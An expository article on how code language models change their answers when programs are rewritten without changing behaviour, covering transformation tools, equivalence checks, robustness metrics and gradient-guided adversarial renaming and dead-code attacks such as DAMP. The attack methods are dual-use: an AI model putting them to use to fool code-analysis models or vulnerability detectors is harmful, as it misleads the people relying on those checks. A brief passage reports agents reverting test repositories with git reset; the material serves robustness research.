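# Brittleness of code models under semantics-preserving program transformations

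## What code models are asked to do, and what a behaviour-preserving change is

A code language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of source code, usually mixed with ordinary prose, to continue a text one piece at a time. Programmers use these models to finish half-written functions, explain unfamiliar code, look for bugs and carry out whole changes to a software project. Source code differs from prose in that anyone can rewrite a program in many ways without changing what it does. A model that relied only on what the program does would give the same answer about every version. Language models often give different answers, a weakness researchers call brittleness, or a lack of robustness.

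Part of the explanation is that a model receives a program as a sequence of tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a word, a piece of a word or a run of spaces. Names, comments and indentation are in the same sequence as operators and loops. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) based the tokenizer for Codex, an early OpenAI code model, on that of the general text model GPT-3. Whitespace was the largest source of inefficiency, and adding tokens for runs of spaces let them represent code with about 30% fewer tokens.

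By contrast, an interpreter, the software that runs a Python program, first parses the text into an abstract syntax tree. The tree's nodes stand for constructs such as a loop, an assignment or an addition, and its branches show which constructs contain which others. The tree omits comments and most spacing, and a local variable's name mainly serves to connect the places that mention it.

### One function and seven rewrites

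This short function adds up a list:

```python
def sum_list(numbers):
    total = 0
    size = len(numbers)
    for i in range(size):
        total = total + numbers[i]
    return total
```

On the input `[3, 9, 2]` it returns 14. Its identifiers, the names a programmer chose for a variable, function, parameter or class, are `sum_list`, `numbers`, `total`, `size` and `i`. Anonymous renaming replaces them with neutral placeholders:

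```python
def func0(var0):
    var1 = 0
    var2 = len(var0)
    for var3 in range(var2):
        var1 = var1 + var0[var3]
    return var1
```

Misleading renaming uses names that suggest a different behaviour, here a search for the maximum:

```python
def find_max(numbers):
    largest = 0
    size = len(numbers)
    for i in range(size):
        largest = largest + numbers[i]
    return largest
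```

Dead code is code that never runs or never affects the result. The length of a list cannot be negative, so the added branch below does nothing:

```python
def sum_list(numbers):
    total = 0
    size = len(numbers)
    if size < 0:
        total = 100
    for i in range(size):
        total = total + numbers[i]
    return total
```

The first two statements do not depend on each other, so they can trade places:

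```python
def sum_list(numbers):
    size = len(numbers)
    total = 0
    for i in range(size):
        total = total + numbers[i]
    return total
```

A `while` loop can do the work of the `for` loop:

```python
def sum_list(numbers):
    total = 0
    size = len(numbers)
    i = 0
    while i < size:
        total = total + numbers[i]
        i = i + 1
    return total
```

Reformatting moves only spaces and line breaks, with a semicolon where Python needs one:

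```python
def sum_list( numbers ):
    total=0; size=len(numbers)

    for i in range(size): total=total+numbers[i]
    return total
```

And a comment can be false:

```python
def sum_list(numbers):
    # Return the largest number in the list.
    total = 0
    size = len(numbers)
    for i in range(size):
        total = total + numbers[i]
    return total
```

All eight versions return 14 on `[3, 9, 2]` and 0 on an empty list, and they agree on every other list. If the list contains a word, each stops with the same type of error.

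A semantics-preserving transformation changes a program's text without changing its observable behaviour on any input. Observable behaviour covers returned values, printed output, errors, and effects on files or other outside state. Small differences in running time usually do not count. A variant is a program produced by applying one or more such transformations to an original.

Some of these transformations change a program's structure much more than others. Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, sorted their transformations by how they affect the syntax tree. Renaming a variable changes only the labels on the tree's leaves, and swapping two statements reorders two subtrees. Inserting an unused statement adds a few nodes, and exchanging one kind of loop for another removes nodes and adds new ones. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), who built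 a renaming test called Face/Off, similarly distinguish a program's functionality, meaning the outputs and outside effects it produces for given inputs, from its internal operations. Renaming changes neither, whereas a rewritten loop may reach the same result through different steps.

Preserving behaviour on every input is a strict requirement. Replacing the whole loop with Python's built-in `sum` can change the last digits of a total of decimal fractions, because `sum` has added them by a more accurate method since version 3.12. Renaming the parameter breaks any caller that writes `sum_list(numbers=[3, 9, 2])`. A tester therefore has to check that a change preserves behaviour, at the least by running both versions.

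### What a program does and what its author meant

Suppose a programmer finds a function called `find_max` in a project and has no other version to compare it with. Tracing the code shows that it returns 14 on `[3, 9, 2]`, but not whether 14 is the right result. The author may have wanted a sum and chosen a bad name, or wanted a maximum and written a bad body. The name is evidence of what the function was for, but possibly poor evidence.

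The same doubt arises in real projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) discusses a report about scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. A user noticed that one function accepted a setting called `copy` and then ignored it. An engineer could see this in the code but still had to decide whether it was intended or a bug. The maintainers eventually kept the unused setting for the time being and added a warning that it would be removed, a solution nobody could have derived from the code.

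A surface cue is a feature of the text, such as a name, comment or layout, that can hint at behaviour but does not determine it. Misleading renaming changes a surface cue and preserves behaviour, but it can change what a reasonable reader would think the author intended. How much this change in apparent intent matters depends on the task.

### The tasks, and what fixes the right answer

In output prediction, a model must state what a program returns on a given input without running it. The correct answer depends only on what the code does, so the same function returns 14 whether it is named `sum_list` or `find_max`, and an answer of 9 is wrong in both cases.

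*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) is the standard benchmark (a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule). It contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input and the output that running it produced. Gu and colleagues had a language model, Code Llama 34B, write about 102,000 candidate functions around common operations on strings, lists and dictionaries. They discarded functions that involved randomness or heavy arithmetic, or that a good programmer could not work out in a minute or so. One function strips trailing letters "a" from a string and then trailing letters "e". Given `"xxxxaaee"`, GPT-4 answered `"xxxx"`, but the correct output is `"xxxxaa"` because the string ends in "e", so the first step removes nothing.

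CRUXEval prompts models to give a function's output "even if the function is incorrect or incomplete", so what the programmer intended doesn't matter. The benchmark also names every function `f`, so the originals already lack one of the strongest surface cues. GPT-4 got 63% of the outputs right when it answered directly and 81% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Two years later, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, measured about 99% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Because the originals are nearly solved, the robustness drop, which is accuracy on originals minus accuracy on variants in percentage points, is more informative. Spiess and colleagues treat output prediction as a proxy for understanding but concede that it is a coarse one, since small synthetic functions leave out most of what makes large systems hard to follow.

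Summarization means writing a sentence that says what a piece of code does. The code rules out false summaries ("returns the largest number" is false of `find_max`), but many true ones remain. The usual scores measure word overlap with a programmer's description, so they depend partly on what that programmer intended to say. Many of these descriptions come from CodeSearchNet, a collection that Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *CodeSearchNet Challenge*, gathered from public repositories, where programmers store code and its history. It holds about 6 million functions in six programming languages, some 2 million of them paired with their documentation. Husain and colleagues warn that some of the comments are out of date with the code, so a summary can be true of the code and still score badly.

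CodeSearchNet also serves for code search, where a model ranks functions by how well they match a request in plain language. The usual score, mean reciprocal rank, is the average across queries of one divided by the right function's rank. A function is right if its code does what the searcher wants, but in practice the words matter a great deal. In Husain and colleagues' trials on expert-judged queries, the best baseline was a model that ignores word order, and an ordinary keyword search engine came close to the neural models. A common error was to return a function that does the reverse of the request, such as `stringToInt` for "convert int to string".

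Code generation starts from a description and asks for a program. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval for this purpose: 164 Python problems, each with a function's first line, a docstring (a text inside the function that describes it) and an average of 7.7 tests. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes all the tests. If a model produces *n* attempts at a problem and *c* of them pass, the estimate for that problem is

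$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and the score is the average over problems. For pass@1 this reduces to *c*/*n*, the share of attempts that pass. No finished program exists to fix the answer; the docstring states the intent and the tests stand in for it. They do so imperfectly. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), a stricter set of tests called HumanEval+ lowered almost every score, with pass@1 falling by up to 19.3%.

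Fault localization means finding the line or function that contains a bug, and repair means correcting it. Both depend on intent, because a bug is a departure from what the program should do. If a function named `sum_list` has a minus sign where the plus sign belongs, its name makes the fault obvious. Under the name `func0`, the same code is a correct program for subtracting a list of numbers from zero. A failing test or a bug report can supply the missing intent, and a fair evaluation of either task must include one if it removes the names.

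The largest task is issue resolution. A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it search, edit and test a repository. It receives a bug report or feature request and must produce a patch, a set of edits to the code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 such tasks from 12 Python repositories that average 438,000 lines of code. A patch succeeds if the tests for the issue, which failed before, now pass and the tests for existing features still pass. The resolve rate is the share of an agent's runs whose patch passes the task's tests. It depends on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, as well as the model. OpenAI notes that GPT-4's resolve rate on a 300-task subset ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% as the scaffold changed.

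These tasks all depend on intent, which issue text often conveys badly. OpenAI had developers screen 1,699 of the tasks and released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that passed. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) provides 1,865 harder tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 repositories. It adds written requirements and any class and function names that the tests expect. Those names are part of the specification, so a tester who renames them in the repository must also rename them in the task.

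Both sets have turned out to contain many flawed tasks. In OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, often because the tests require details that the task never states, and withdraws an earlier recommendation to use it. These flaws affect a comparison between original and altered repositories less than they affect an absolute score, because the same tests are used for both versions. But a task whose tests reject every reasonable patch fails in both versions, which makes the measured drop smaller than the real one.

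### What a changed answer might mean

Rabin and colleagues state that a model's output should not differ between programs that behave the same, which is the rule behind most of these tests. They illustrate it with code2vec, an older and much smaller network that guesses a Java method's name from its body. It correctly named one method `compareTo`. When they renamed a single parameter from `other` to `var0`, the guess became `getCount`.

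The word `other` clearly influenced that prediction, but this doesn't show that the network ignored everything else, or that it was wrong to use the word at all. The rule is strictest for output prediction, where names don't affect the correct answer. Even there, a changed answer has several possible causes. Dead code gives the model more to trace. Memorization, answering from a stored copy of a benchmark item or repository seen in training, can make the original look easier than it is. Models also vary from one attempt to the next, although this effect is small in a large test. Using repeated attempts at each problem, Gu and colleagues put it at about 0.2 percentage points over 800 problems.

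The content of a wrong answer helps to separate these causes. If a model predicts that `find_max` returns 9 on `[3, 9, 2]`, it has given the answer that the name suggests. If it predicts 13, it has more likely made an arithmetic error. Shen and colleagues use this idea when they check whether answers move towards the meaning of a misleading name. The correct answer, 14, is also ambiguous, since a model might give it by following the loop or by recognising a familiar pattern for adding up a list. Spiess and colleagues regard it as an open question whether models simulate programs internally or use sophisticated pattern matching. The tests are meant to settle a narrower question, which is whether a change in the model's answer when only the program's text has changed shows that the model reads surface form in place of semantics.

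## Making altered programs and checking that they still behave the same

A brittleness test must change a program's text but not its behavior, and this is harder to guarantee than the short examples above suggest. Researchers need hundreds or thousands of variants, so they write tools to generate them automatically, and a small mistake in one of these tools can change the behavior of many variants.

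### From original to variant

Most tools parse the program into a tree, find eligible sites, rewrite some or all of them, print the tree as text again, and check the result. A site is eligible if its code matches the rewrite rule's pattern and meets the conditions under which the rule is safe.

Suppose the rule turns `a < b` into `b > a`, and the program is the version of `sum_list` with a `while` loop. The tool finds one match, `i < size`. Both sides are plain variables, so the order in which Python reads them doesn't matter, and the tool can write `size > i`. It then prints the new program and confirms that the program still returns 14 on `[3, 9, 2]`. The same rule would be wrong for `next_id() < next_id()` if each call returns a higher number than the last, because the swap would change the result from true to false.

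Printing the altered program can also introduce unintended changes. An ordinary syntax tree lacks comments and spacing, so a tool that prints from one deletes every comment and reformats the file. A test of renaming then also measures the effects of comment removal and reformatting. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using LibCST, a parser that keeps comments and spacing. Alternatively, a tester can print the unaltered program with the same tool and use the output as the baseline.

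The hardest step is deciding which sites are eligible for a transformation. In a short function all the relevant code is visible, but in a repository a name may refer to something in another file, and the types of values are often unstated. Mahmud and colleagues skip any site whose eligibility they can't establish from the code.

### When each kind of change is safe

*Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, 2025) collects 94 transformations from 28 publications, 25 of which rename variables. The table covers the main families for Python. Many of its conditions match those Mahmud and colleagues wrote for their 14 transformations.

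| Change | Safe when | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a local variable | The tool changes every reference in its scope, and the new name is unused there | The function looks up `locals()["total"]` |
| Rename a parameter | Callers pass the argument by position, or the tool updates them | `sum_list(numbers=[3, 9, 2])` stops with an error |
| Rename a function, method or class | The tool can find every use, including those in other files | `getattr(doc, "save")` finds a method from a string |
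| Insert a dead branch | Its condition is always false, and it assigns to no name that the function uses | A global variable becomes local (shown below) |
| Add an unused method | The class does not inspect or control its own attributes | The class forwards unknown method names to another object, and the new method intercepts one |
| Swap two statements | Neither changes anything the other uses, has an outside effect or can raise an error | Both read the next line of the same file |
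| Swap the operands of `+` | Both operands are numbers | `"ab" + "cd"` now gives `"cdab"` |
| Swap `if` and `else` branches | The tool negates the whole condition | `a or b` becomes `not a or b`, which negates only `a` |
| Split `if a and b` into nested `if`s | The tool copies any `else` branch to both levels | With only an inner `else`, nothing runs when `a` is false |
| Turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop | The loop advances before every `continue` | `continue` skips `i = i + 1`, and the loop never ends |
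| Reformat | Block structure and text inside strings stay the same | Removing spaces from a multi-line string changes its value |
| Add, change or delete comments | No software reads them, and they are not docstrings | The program prints its docstring as help text |

Dead code looks like the safest of these. Yefet, Alon and Yahav, in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019), held that a tool can rename variables and add dead code without any semantic analysis, while reordering needs a deeper one. They worked with Java and C#, whose compilers settle most names before a program runs. Python is less forgiving:

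```python
rate = 0.2

def add_tax(price):
    if False:
        rate = 0
    return price * (1 + rate)
```

Adding the branch makes `add_tax(100)` stop with an error instead of returning 120. Python treats a name as local if the function assigns to it anywhere, even in code that never runs, so the last line tries to read a local `rate` that has no value.

Whether swapping operands preserves a program's behavior depends on their types, because a Python class can define its own `+`, so `a + b` may not equal `b + a`. Mahmud and colleagues run a type-inference tool and swap operands only when it identifies both as types for which the order doesn't matter.

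Strict conditions limit how much of a program can be changed. Their renaming rule, for example, leaves alone function names, parameters, loop variables, variables that receive the result of a call and variables assigned more than once, so it would rename nothing in `sum_list`. A small robustness drop under such a rule is therefore weak evidence of how much a model depends on names. The Face/Off test renames much more, including the function itself. Shen and colleagues could do this because they worked with short snippets and left names defined elsewhere unchanged. When their tool failed on a snippet, they finished the renaming by hand so that every naming condition covered the same 600 samples. Dropping the failures would have removed hard-to-rename programs from some conditions but not others.

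### Reordering functions by their dependencies

Python runs a file from top to bottom, and a `def` statement creates a function without running its body. But Python does evaluate default arguments at that moment, and it also applies decorators, which are functions written with `@` that receive the new function and return a replacement. Here are four functions with two such dependencies:

```python
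def default_rate():
    return 0.2

def logged(f):
    return f

def price(amount, rate=default_rate()):
    return amount * (1 + rate)

@logged
def report(amount):
    return price(amount)
```

`price` has to come after `default_rate`, and `report` has to come after `logged`. `report` can come before `price`, even though it calls `price`, because the call happens after both are defined.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, turn these rules into a graph with a node for each definition and an arrow for each dependency that matters at definition time. They apply a randomized topological sort, which produces an order that respects every arrow. The simplest version places one function at a time, chosen at random from those whose dependencies are already in place. The first function is either `default_rate` or `logged`. If it is `default_rate`, the next is either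 `logged` or `price`.

Of the 24 possible orders, 6 are valid. The simple version doesn't choose among them uniformly. It gives the order `default_rate`, `price`, `logged`, `report` a 1 in 4 chance and the original order a 1 in 8 chance. Chen and colleagues specify a uniform choice. For a short file, a tester can do this by listing the valid orders and picking one at random. Statements that can't move stay where they are, and functions and classes are reordered only within the stretches between those statements.

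A function body can still contain a hidden dependency. If `logged` called `default_rate`, then defining `report` would require `default_rate` to exist, even though the definition of `report` doesn't mention it. A graph built only from the names in decorators and default arguments would lack that arrow, and the error would appear only when someone ran the file.

### What a manual check of published tools found

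Hort and colleagues collected 28 publications, 19 of which shared their code. They took four repositories that worked on C or C++ and offered several transformations each, 39 in total. They applied each transformation to functions from Devign, a set of 27,318 C and C++ functions labeled for security vulnerabilities, and read up to 20 of the altered functions. For 23 of the 39 transformations, they found at least one altered function that behaved differently from its original.

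One rule moved a variable's declaration into the first loop that used it:

```c
for (unsigned i = 0; i < 10; i++)
    foo();
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++)
    bar();
```

The original program declared `i` above both loops, but after the change, the second loop refers to a variable that is no longer in scope. Another tool's renaming rule did not handle assembly code embedded in the C functions. Some rules required a whole file, with its imports and main function, so Hort and colleagues could not use them on single functions.

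Older robustness figures therefore probably overstate brittleness, though by an unknown amount. If a rewrite breaks a program, a model that changes its answer may be right to do so, yet the test counts the change as an error. But 23 of 39 is a count of rules, and one bad result was enough to reject a rule, so it doesn't measure what share of the variants in earlier experiments was wrong. Some failures also arose because Devign contains code the tools weren't designed to handle.

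Faulty transformations are unlikely to explain all of the changed predictions, though. Using only the 16 transformations that survived, Hort and colleagues found that two vulnerability detectors changed their predictions on 49% of variants. The detectors were weak, with accuracies of about 65% and 62% on data where always answering "not vulnerable" would score about 54%, so many of their predictions may have been borderline. Some of the 16 transformations may also be incorrect. If a transformation breaks 14% of programs, a random sample of 20 will still contain no failures about 5% of the time.

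### Four ways to check a variant

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether the two behave the same, which follows from a theorem Henry Rice proved in 1953. Testers therefore choose a check that suits the transformation and the task.

To check a renaming, Shen and colleagues confirm that the syntax trees of the original and renamed programs are identical apart from the renamed identifiers. This check is fast and rules out any accidental change to the structure. But a comparison that ignores names would accept a variant in which `total` and `size` had both become `x`, so the tester must also confirm that different variables keep different names. The check also can't detect code that looks things up by name, so Shen and colleagues exclude such cases beforehand.

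The check is simpler when the task is to predict a program's output, because each question concerns one input. Running the altered program on that input shows whether the recorded answer is still correct. The two programs may still differ on other inputs, but this doesn't make the question unfair.

The tests that come with a benchmark may be too few to show whether a rewritten program still behaves the same. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six language models to simplify or speed up Python programs without changing their behaviour. They then used differential fuzzing, which meant running each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs and comparing the outputs. Of 3,538 rewrites, 933 gave a different output on at least one input, and 202 of these had passed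 all the benchmark's tests. Assuming that every equivalent rewrite also passes, about 7% of the rewrites that pass the tests are wrong. Having more tests did not in itself help, since the benchmark with about 21 tests per program missed a slightly larger share of the faulty rewrites than the one with about 8. *DIFUZZI* (2026) automates this kind of fuzzing in a public tool that needs no existing tests.

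The practical way to check a whole repository is to run its test suite. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 transformations separately, at every eligible site, to the Python projects SymPy for symbolic mathematics (12,994 tests), sqlfluff for checking database queries (10,060) and xarray for labelled arrays (19,917). In about 600,000 comparisons, every test gave the same outcome as before the transformation.

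This is good evidence that the rules were carefully designed, but Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't proof, because a test suite can't reveal changes in code it never runs or behaviour it never compares. They also did not repeat the check on each variant they later used, some of which came from other projects. They argue that a series of behaviour-preserving steps must preserve behaviour, which is true if every step preserves behaviour on every program it is applied to, including programs that earlier steps have altered.

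Chen and colleagues test each reordered or rewritten repository individually. Their tasks are unresolved bug reports, so the tests that passed before must still pass, and the tests for the bug must still fail. The second condition excludes rewrites that fix the bug by accident. Human reviewers also inspected 100 sampled instances for each kind of change to confirm that the task was the same and that the agent had equivalent information, which tests cannot establish. There were too many instances for people to review them all.

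### Variants that no programmer would write

A variant can pass all these checks and still look very strange. Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, give the example of a Java parameter renamed from `val1` to `b5saeqw1`. After interviewing four senior developers, they defined a change as unnatural if it makes the code harder to read or breaks its coding conventions. Ten developers then judged about 1,100 transformed versions of real bugs. They considered 58.8% of the changes natural and 19.3% unnatural, and reached no clear verdict on the rest. For changes to whole statements, the unnatural share was 62.4%.

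Natural changes made up 58.8% of all changes and 52.4% of the cases in which a repair tool proved unreliable. They therefore seem to have caused trouble almost in proportion to their number, although Le-Cong and colleagues stress how low the second figure is. Anonymous and misleading renaming are unnatural by the readability criterion, more or less by design. Whether that matters depends on whether the tester cares about everyday code or about what the model relies on.

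Asking people is slow (the judgements took about 60 hours), so some researchers measure naturalness with a language model. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average surprise per token. For a program with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$ it is

$$H=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

and a higher value means less familiar code. Risse and Böhme, in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023), used it to confirm that their 11 transformations did not make code less natural. It is a rough guide, however. Le-Cong and colleagues scored changes by the relative difference in cross-entropy between original and variant, and the score ranked a natural change above an unnatural one only about 70% of the time.

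Language models can also produce the variants. The direct way is to ask a model to rewrite each program, which gives variety but introduces some errors. In *AdvCodeGen* (Jung, Li and colleagues, 2026), 97.19% of such variants compiled and 91.88% passed their unit tests. *Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025) instead had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent transformations and write a program to carry out each one. The resulting tool treats every input consistently and needs no further calls to the model.

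Hooda and colleagues counted how many of 1,000 programs each tool changed and left passing their unit tests. For renaming, the count was 989 for an earlier hand-written tool and 760 for their own. Their tool did better at converting between `for` and `while` loops, with 706 programs against 621. Counts for their 20 new transformations ranged from 11 to 840. A low count may mean that a transformation often breaks programs or that it rarely applies, and these figures can't distinguish between the two.

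The new rules have names such as "Temporal State Inversion with Deferred Execution Queue", and few programmers would write the code they produce. The selection process favours such code because it generates 20 candidate implementations of each rule and keeps the one that scores best on passing tests and on looking different to a model that detects duplicate code. A failure on such a variant is hard to interpret. The model may have relied on surface form in the original, or it may follow semantics reasonably well in familiar code but fail to do so in a style it has rarely seen. Longer code adds to the difficulty. Comparing variants of similar length and cross-entropy would help to separate these explanations, although cross-entropy is too crude to separate them fully.

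A coding agent that notices odd code may undo the transformation, which invalidates the test. Mahmud and colleagues added unused methods and strings containing words from the bug report to see whether they would distract an agent searching for the right place to edit. When a repository contained too many of these, agents often noticed and restored the original files with `git reset`, so the researchers limited each such transformation to five keywords and ten files, apart from the files that the correct patch changes.

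## Random alterations and adversarial attacks as tests

Even a short program has more valid variants than anyone can run. Renaming the variable `total` in `sum_list` to each word in a 50,000-word list gives about 50,000 variants. A tester has to choose a few, and how they choose largely determines what the result means.

A random test changes a program according to a rule set in advance, such as "rename one variable to a placeholder", regardless of the model's output. It estimates average-case robustness, which is how well a model does on randomly drawn variants. An adversarial attack uses the model's responses or gradients to search for a variant that the model gets wrong. A gradient shows how the model's error would change with a small change to its input, and computing one requires the model's weights. Attacks probe worst-case robustness, which is how often a model stays correct on every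 variant tried, or on the most harmful one a search can find.

### Four measures

Suppose we have $N$ programs with correct answers $y_1,\dots,y_N$, and $n$ variants of each program. Let $M(x_i)$ be the model's answer on the original program $x_i$, and $M(x_{ij})$ its answer on the $j$-th variant, $x_{ij}$. $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

The robustness drop compares accuracy on the originals, $A$, with accuracy on the variants, $A'$:

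$$D=100\,(A-A'),\qquad A=\frac1N\sum_i \mathbf 1\{M(x_i)=y_i\},\qquad A'=\frac1{Nn}\sum_i\sum_j \mathbf 1\{M(x_{ij})=y_i\}$$

The share of answers that flip ignores correctness and asks only whether the answer changed:

$$F=\frac1{Nn}\sum_i\sum_j \mathbf 1\{M(x_{ij})\neq M(x_i)\}$$

Worst-of-*n* accuracy is the share of programs for which the model is right on all *n* variants. ReCode, a benchmark of altered prompts for code generation, uses a score of this kind.

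$$W_n=\frac1N\sum_i\prod_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf 1\{M(x_{ij})=y_i\}$$

Attack success rate is the usual score for a search. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, define it over the set $C$ of programs that the model answers correctly before any change:

$$S=\frac{\text{number of programs in } C \text{ for which the search finds a variant that changes the answer}}{\text{number of programs in } C}$$

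If an attack is tried on every program the model originally answered correctly, accuracy under attack is $A(1-S)$, where $A$ is the original accuracy and $S$ is the attack's success rate. A 50% success rate lowers accuracy from 90% to 45%, or from 60% to 30%.

Some tasks need a score that gives partial credit. When a model predicts a method's name, researchers often use F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted words that are in the true name) and recall (the share of the true name's words that the model predicted). If the true name is `computeResult` and the model predicts `compute`, precision is 100%, recall is 50%, and F1 is 67%.

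### A random test in which the measures disagree

Rabin and colleagues ran a random test on code2vec and two other early networks that name Java methods, code2seq and GGNN. Code2vec and code2seq read paths through the syntax tree, while GGNN works on a graph that also records how data flows between variables. The changes included substituting placeholder names, swapping statements, adding unused variables, exchanging loop types, turning `switch` into `if`, and reversing a Boolean variable everywhere it appeared. Applying these changes at one site at a time produced about 2.8 million variants.

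Between 26% and 73% of the answers changed, depending on the network, the transformation and the training data. For code2vec, an average of 34% changed when the transformation added an unused variable, and 65% changed when it swapped two statements.

These figures are a poor measure of how much accuracy the networks lost. When Rabin and colleagues renamed variables in the largest dataset, 42% of code2vec's answers changed, but most changed from one wrong name to another. The paper's breakdown implies that accuracy fell only from 18.7% to 16.8%, a robustness drop of 1.9 points. Code2vec misnamed 17% of the variants whose originals it had named correctly. The same experiment can therefore yield 42%, 1.9 points or 17%, depending on the measure. On the same test, 32% of GGNN's answers changed, but its accuracy rose by 0.4 points.

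Wrong answers consistently changed much more often than right ones. For GGNN, the share that changed ranged from 2% to 9% for initially correct answers and from 31% to 62% for initially wrong ones. A high share of changed answers may therefore mainly mean that a model was guessing.

A robustness drop is meaningful only if $A$ and $A'$ are measured on the same programs. On the largest dataset, code2vec scored an F1 of 37.7 on the whole test set and 62.6 on the variants with `switch` turned into `if`. The second score was higher because methods with `switch` statements were easier for code2vec to name, and it already named 54% of the originals in that group correctly. Averaging within each program first also helps, because making one variant per eligible site gives long methods more weight, and the predictions of code2vec and code2seq changed more often on long methods.

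### How a 5-point loss becomes a 64% failure rate

Suppose a model answers correctly on every original program, and each variant independently has a 5% chance of causing an error. A test with one random variant per program would show an expected robustness drop of 5 points. An adversarial attack on the same model might try up to 20 variants of each program, stopping at the first error. The model answers correctly on all 20 with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, so the attack succeeds on about 64% of programs.

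The second figure rises with the number of variants tried, even though the model stays the same. It is 23% for 5 variants and over 99% for 100. A worst-case score is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with *n*, the number of variants.

It also depends on how failures are spread across programs. If program $i$ has its own chance $p_i$ of failing on a random variant, the share of programs that *n* random tries will break is

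$$1-\frac1N\sum_i (1-p_i)^n$$

Each row below has the same average failure rate.

| How failures are spread | Drop in a random test | Programs broken by 20 random tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every program fails on 5% of its variants | 5 points | 64% |
| A quarter of programs fail on 20%, the rest never | 5 points | 25% |
| A tenth of programs fail on half, the rest never | 5 points | 10% |
| One program in twenty always fails, the rest never | 5 points | 5% |

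Real failures probably cluster somewhat, since some programs are harder than others. If so, the 64% is an upper limit for random tries, but a guided search can exceed it by finding harmful variants that random tries would rarely include.

A tester can learn about clustering cheaply by recording how many variants of each program the model gets right. If it is right on $c_i$ of $m$ randomly drawn variants, then for any $n$ up to $m$ the estimate is

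$$\widehat W_n=\frac1N\sum_i \binom{c_i}{n}\Big/\binom{m}{n}$$

The counting is the same as in pass@*k*, except that every draw must succeed. One set of results then gives both the average and the curve from $n=1$ to $n=m$.

Random variation in a model's answers inflates worst-case failure rates. A model that errs 1% of the time on any input, altered or not, will fail at least once in 20 attempts on 18% of programs. To control for this, testers can also run the unaltered program 20 times and compare the two failure rates. This control is even more important for coding agents, whose runs vary a good deal.

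### How attacks find harmful variants

With the model's weights, an attacker can calculate which names look promising. Yefet, Alon and Yahav, in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, call their method DAMP. It represents a variable's name as a vector $v$ with a 1 at that name's position in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. It then computes how the model's loss $J$, a measure of its error, would respond to changes in $v$, and takes the name with the largest entry in

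$$v+\eta\,\nabla_v J(\theta,x,y)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Training uses the same kind of gradient to adjust the weights $\theta$ and reduce the error. DAMP leaves the weights alone and adjusts the program to increase it. A gradient is reliable only for small changes, and switching from one name to another is a large one, so DAMP runs the model on the renamed program to see whether the answer really changed. If it did not, the search continues from the new name.

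A targeted attack alters the program to push the model toward a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. For example, code2vec correctly names a sorting method `sort` with 98.5% confidence. Renaming the variable `array` to `ttypes` changes the prediction to `contains` with 99.97% confidence. Adding an unused variable called `upperhexdigits` to the original method instead changes the prediction to `escape`.

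Against code2vec, DAMP tried at most six names per variable, because it took no more than two steps and followed the two best names at each. It changed 94% of correct answers, while the same number of random names changed 66%. In Rabin and colleagues' test, a single placeholder name changed 17%. That last figure is only loosely comparable, because the two groups trained their copies of code2vec separately, but it shows how strongly the result depends on the number of tries and the choice of names.

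Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) extended the search to other transformations in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*. Their method first applies a transformation but leaves one name or string blank, as in `if (false) { int HOLE = 0; }`, which produces what they call a program sketch. A gradient step similar to DAMP's then fills the hole. The method tries each transformation, or each sequence of several, and keeps the program on which the model does worst. Eight transformations give 32,768 sequences of length five, so for longer attacks they tried only a random sample.

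They also filled the same holes at random, which isolates the effect of the search. The figures are losses in F1 for two networks that name methods. On the original programs, seq2seq, which reads code as a plain sequence of word pieces, scored 37.8, and code2seq scored 41.4.

| Transformation | seq2seq: random filling | seq2seq: gradient filling | code2seq: random filling | code2seq: gradient filling |
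|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Rename a parameter | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Add dead code | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Add a print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Wrap the body in `try`/`catch` | 2.5 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 |

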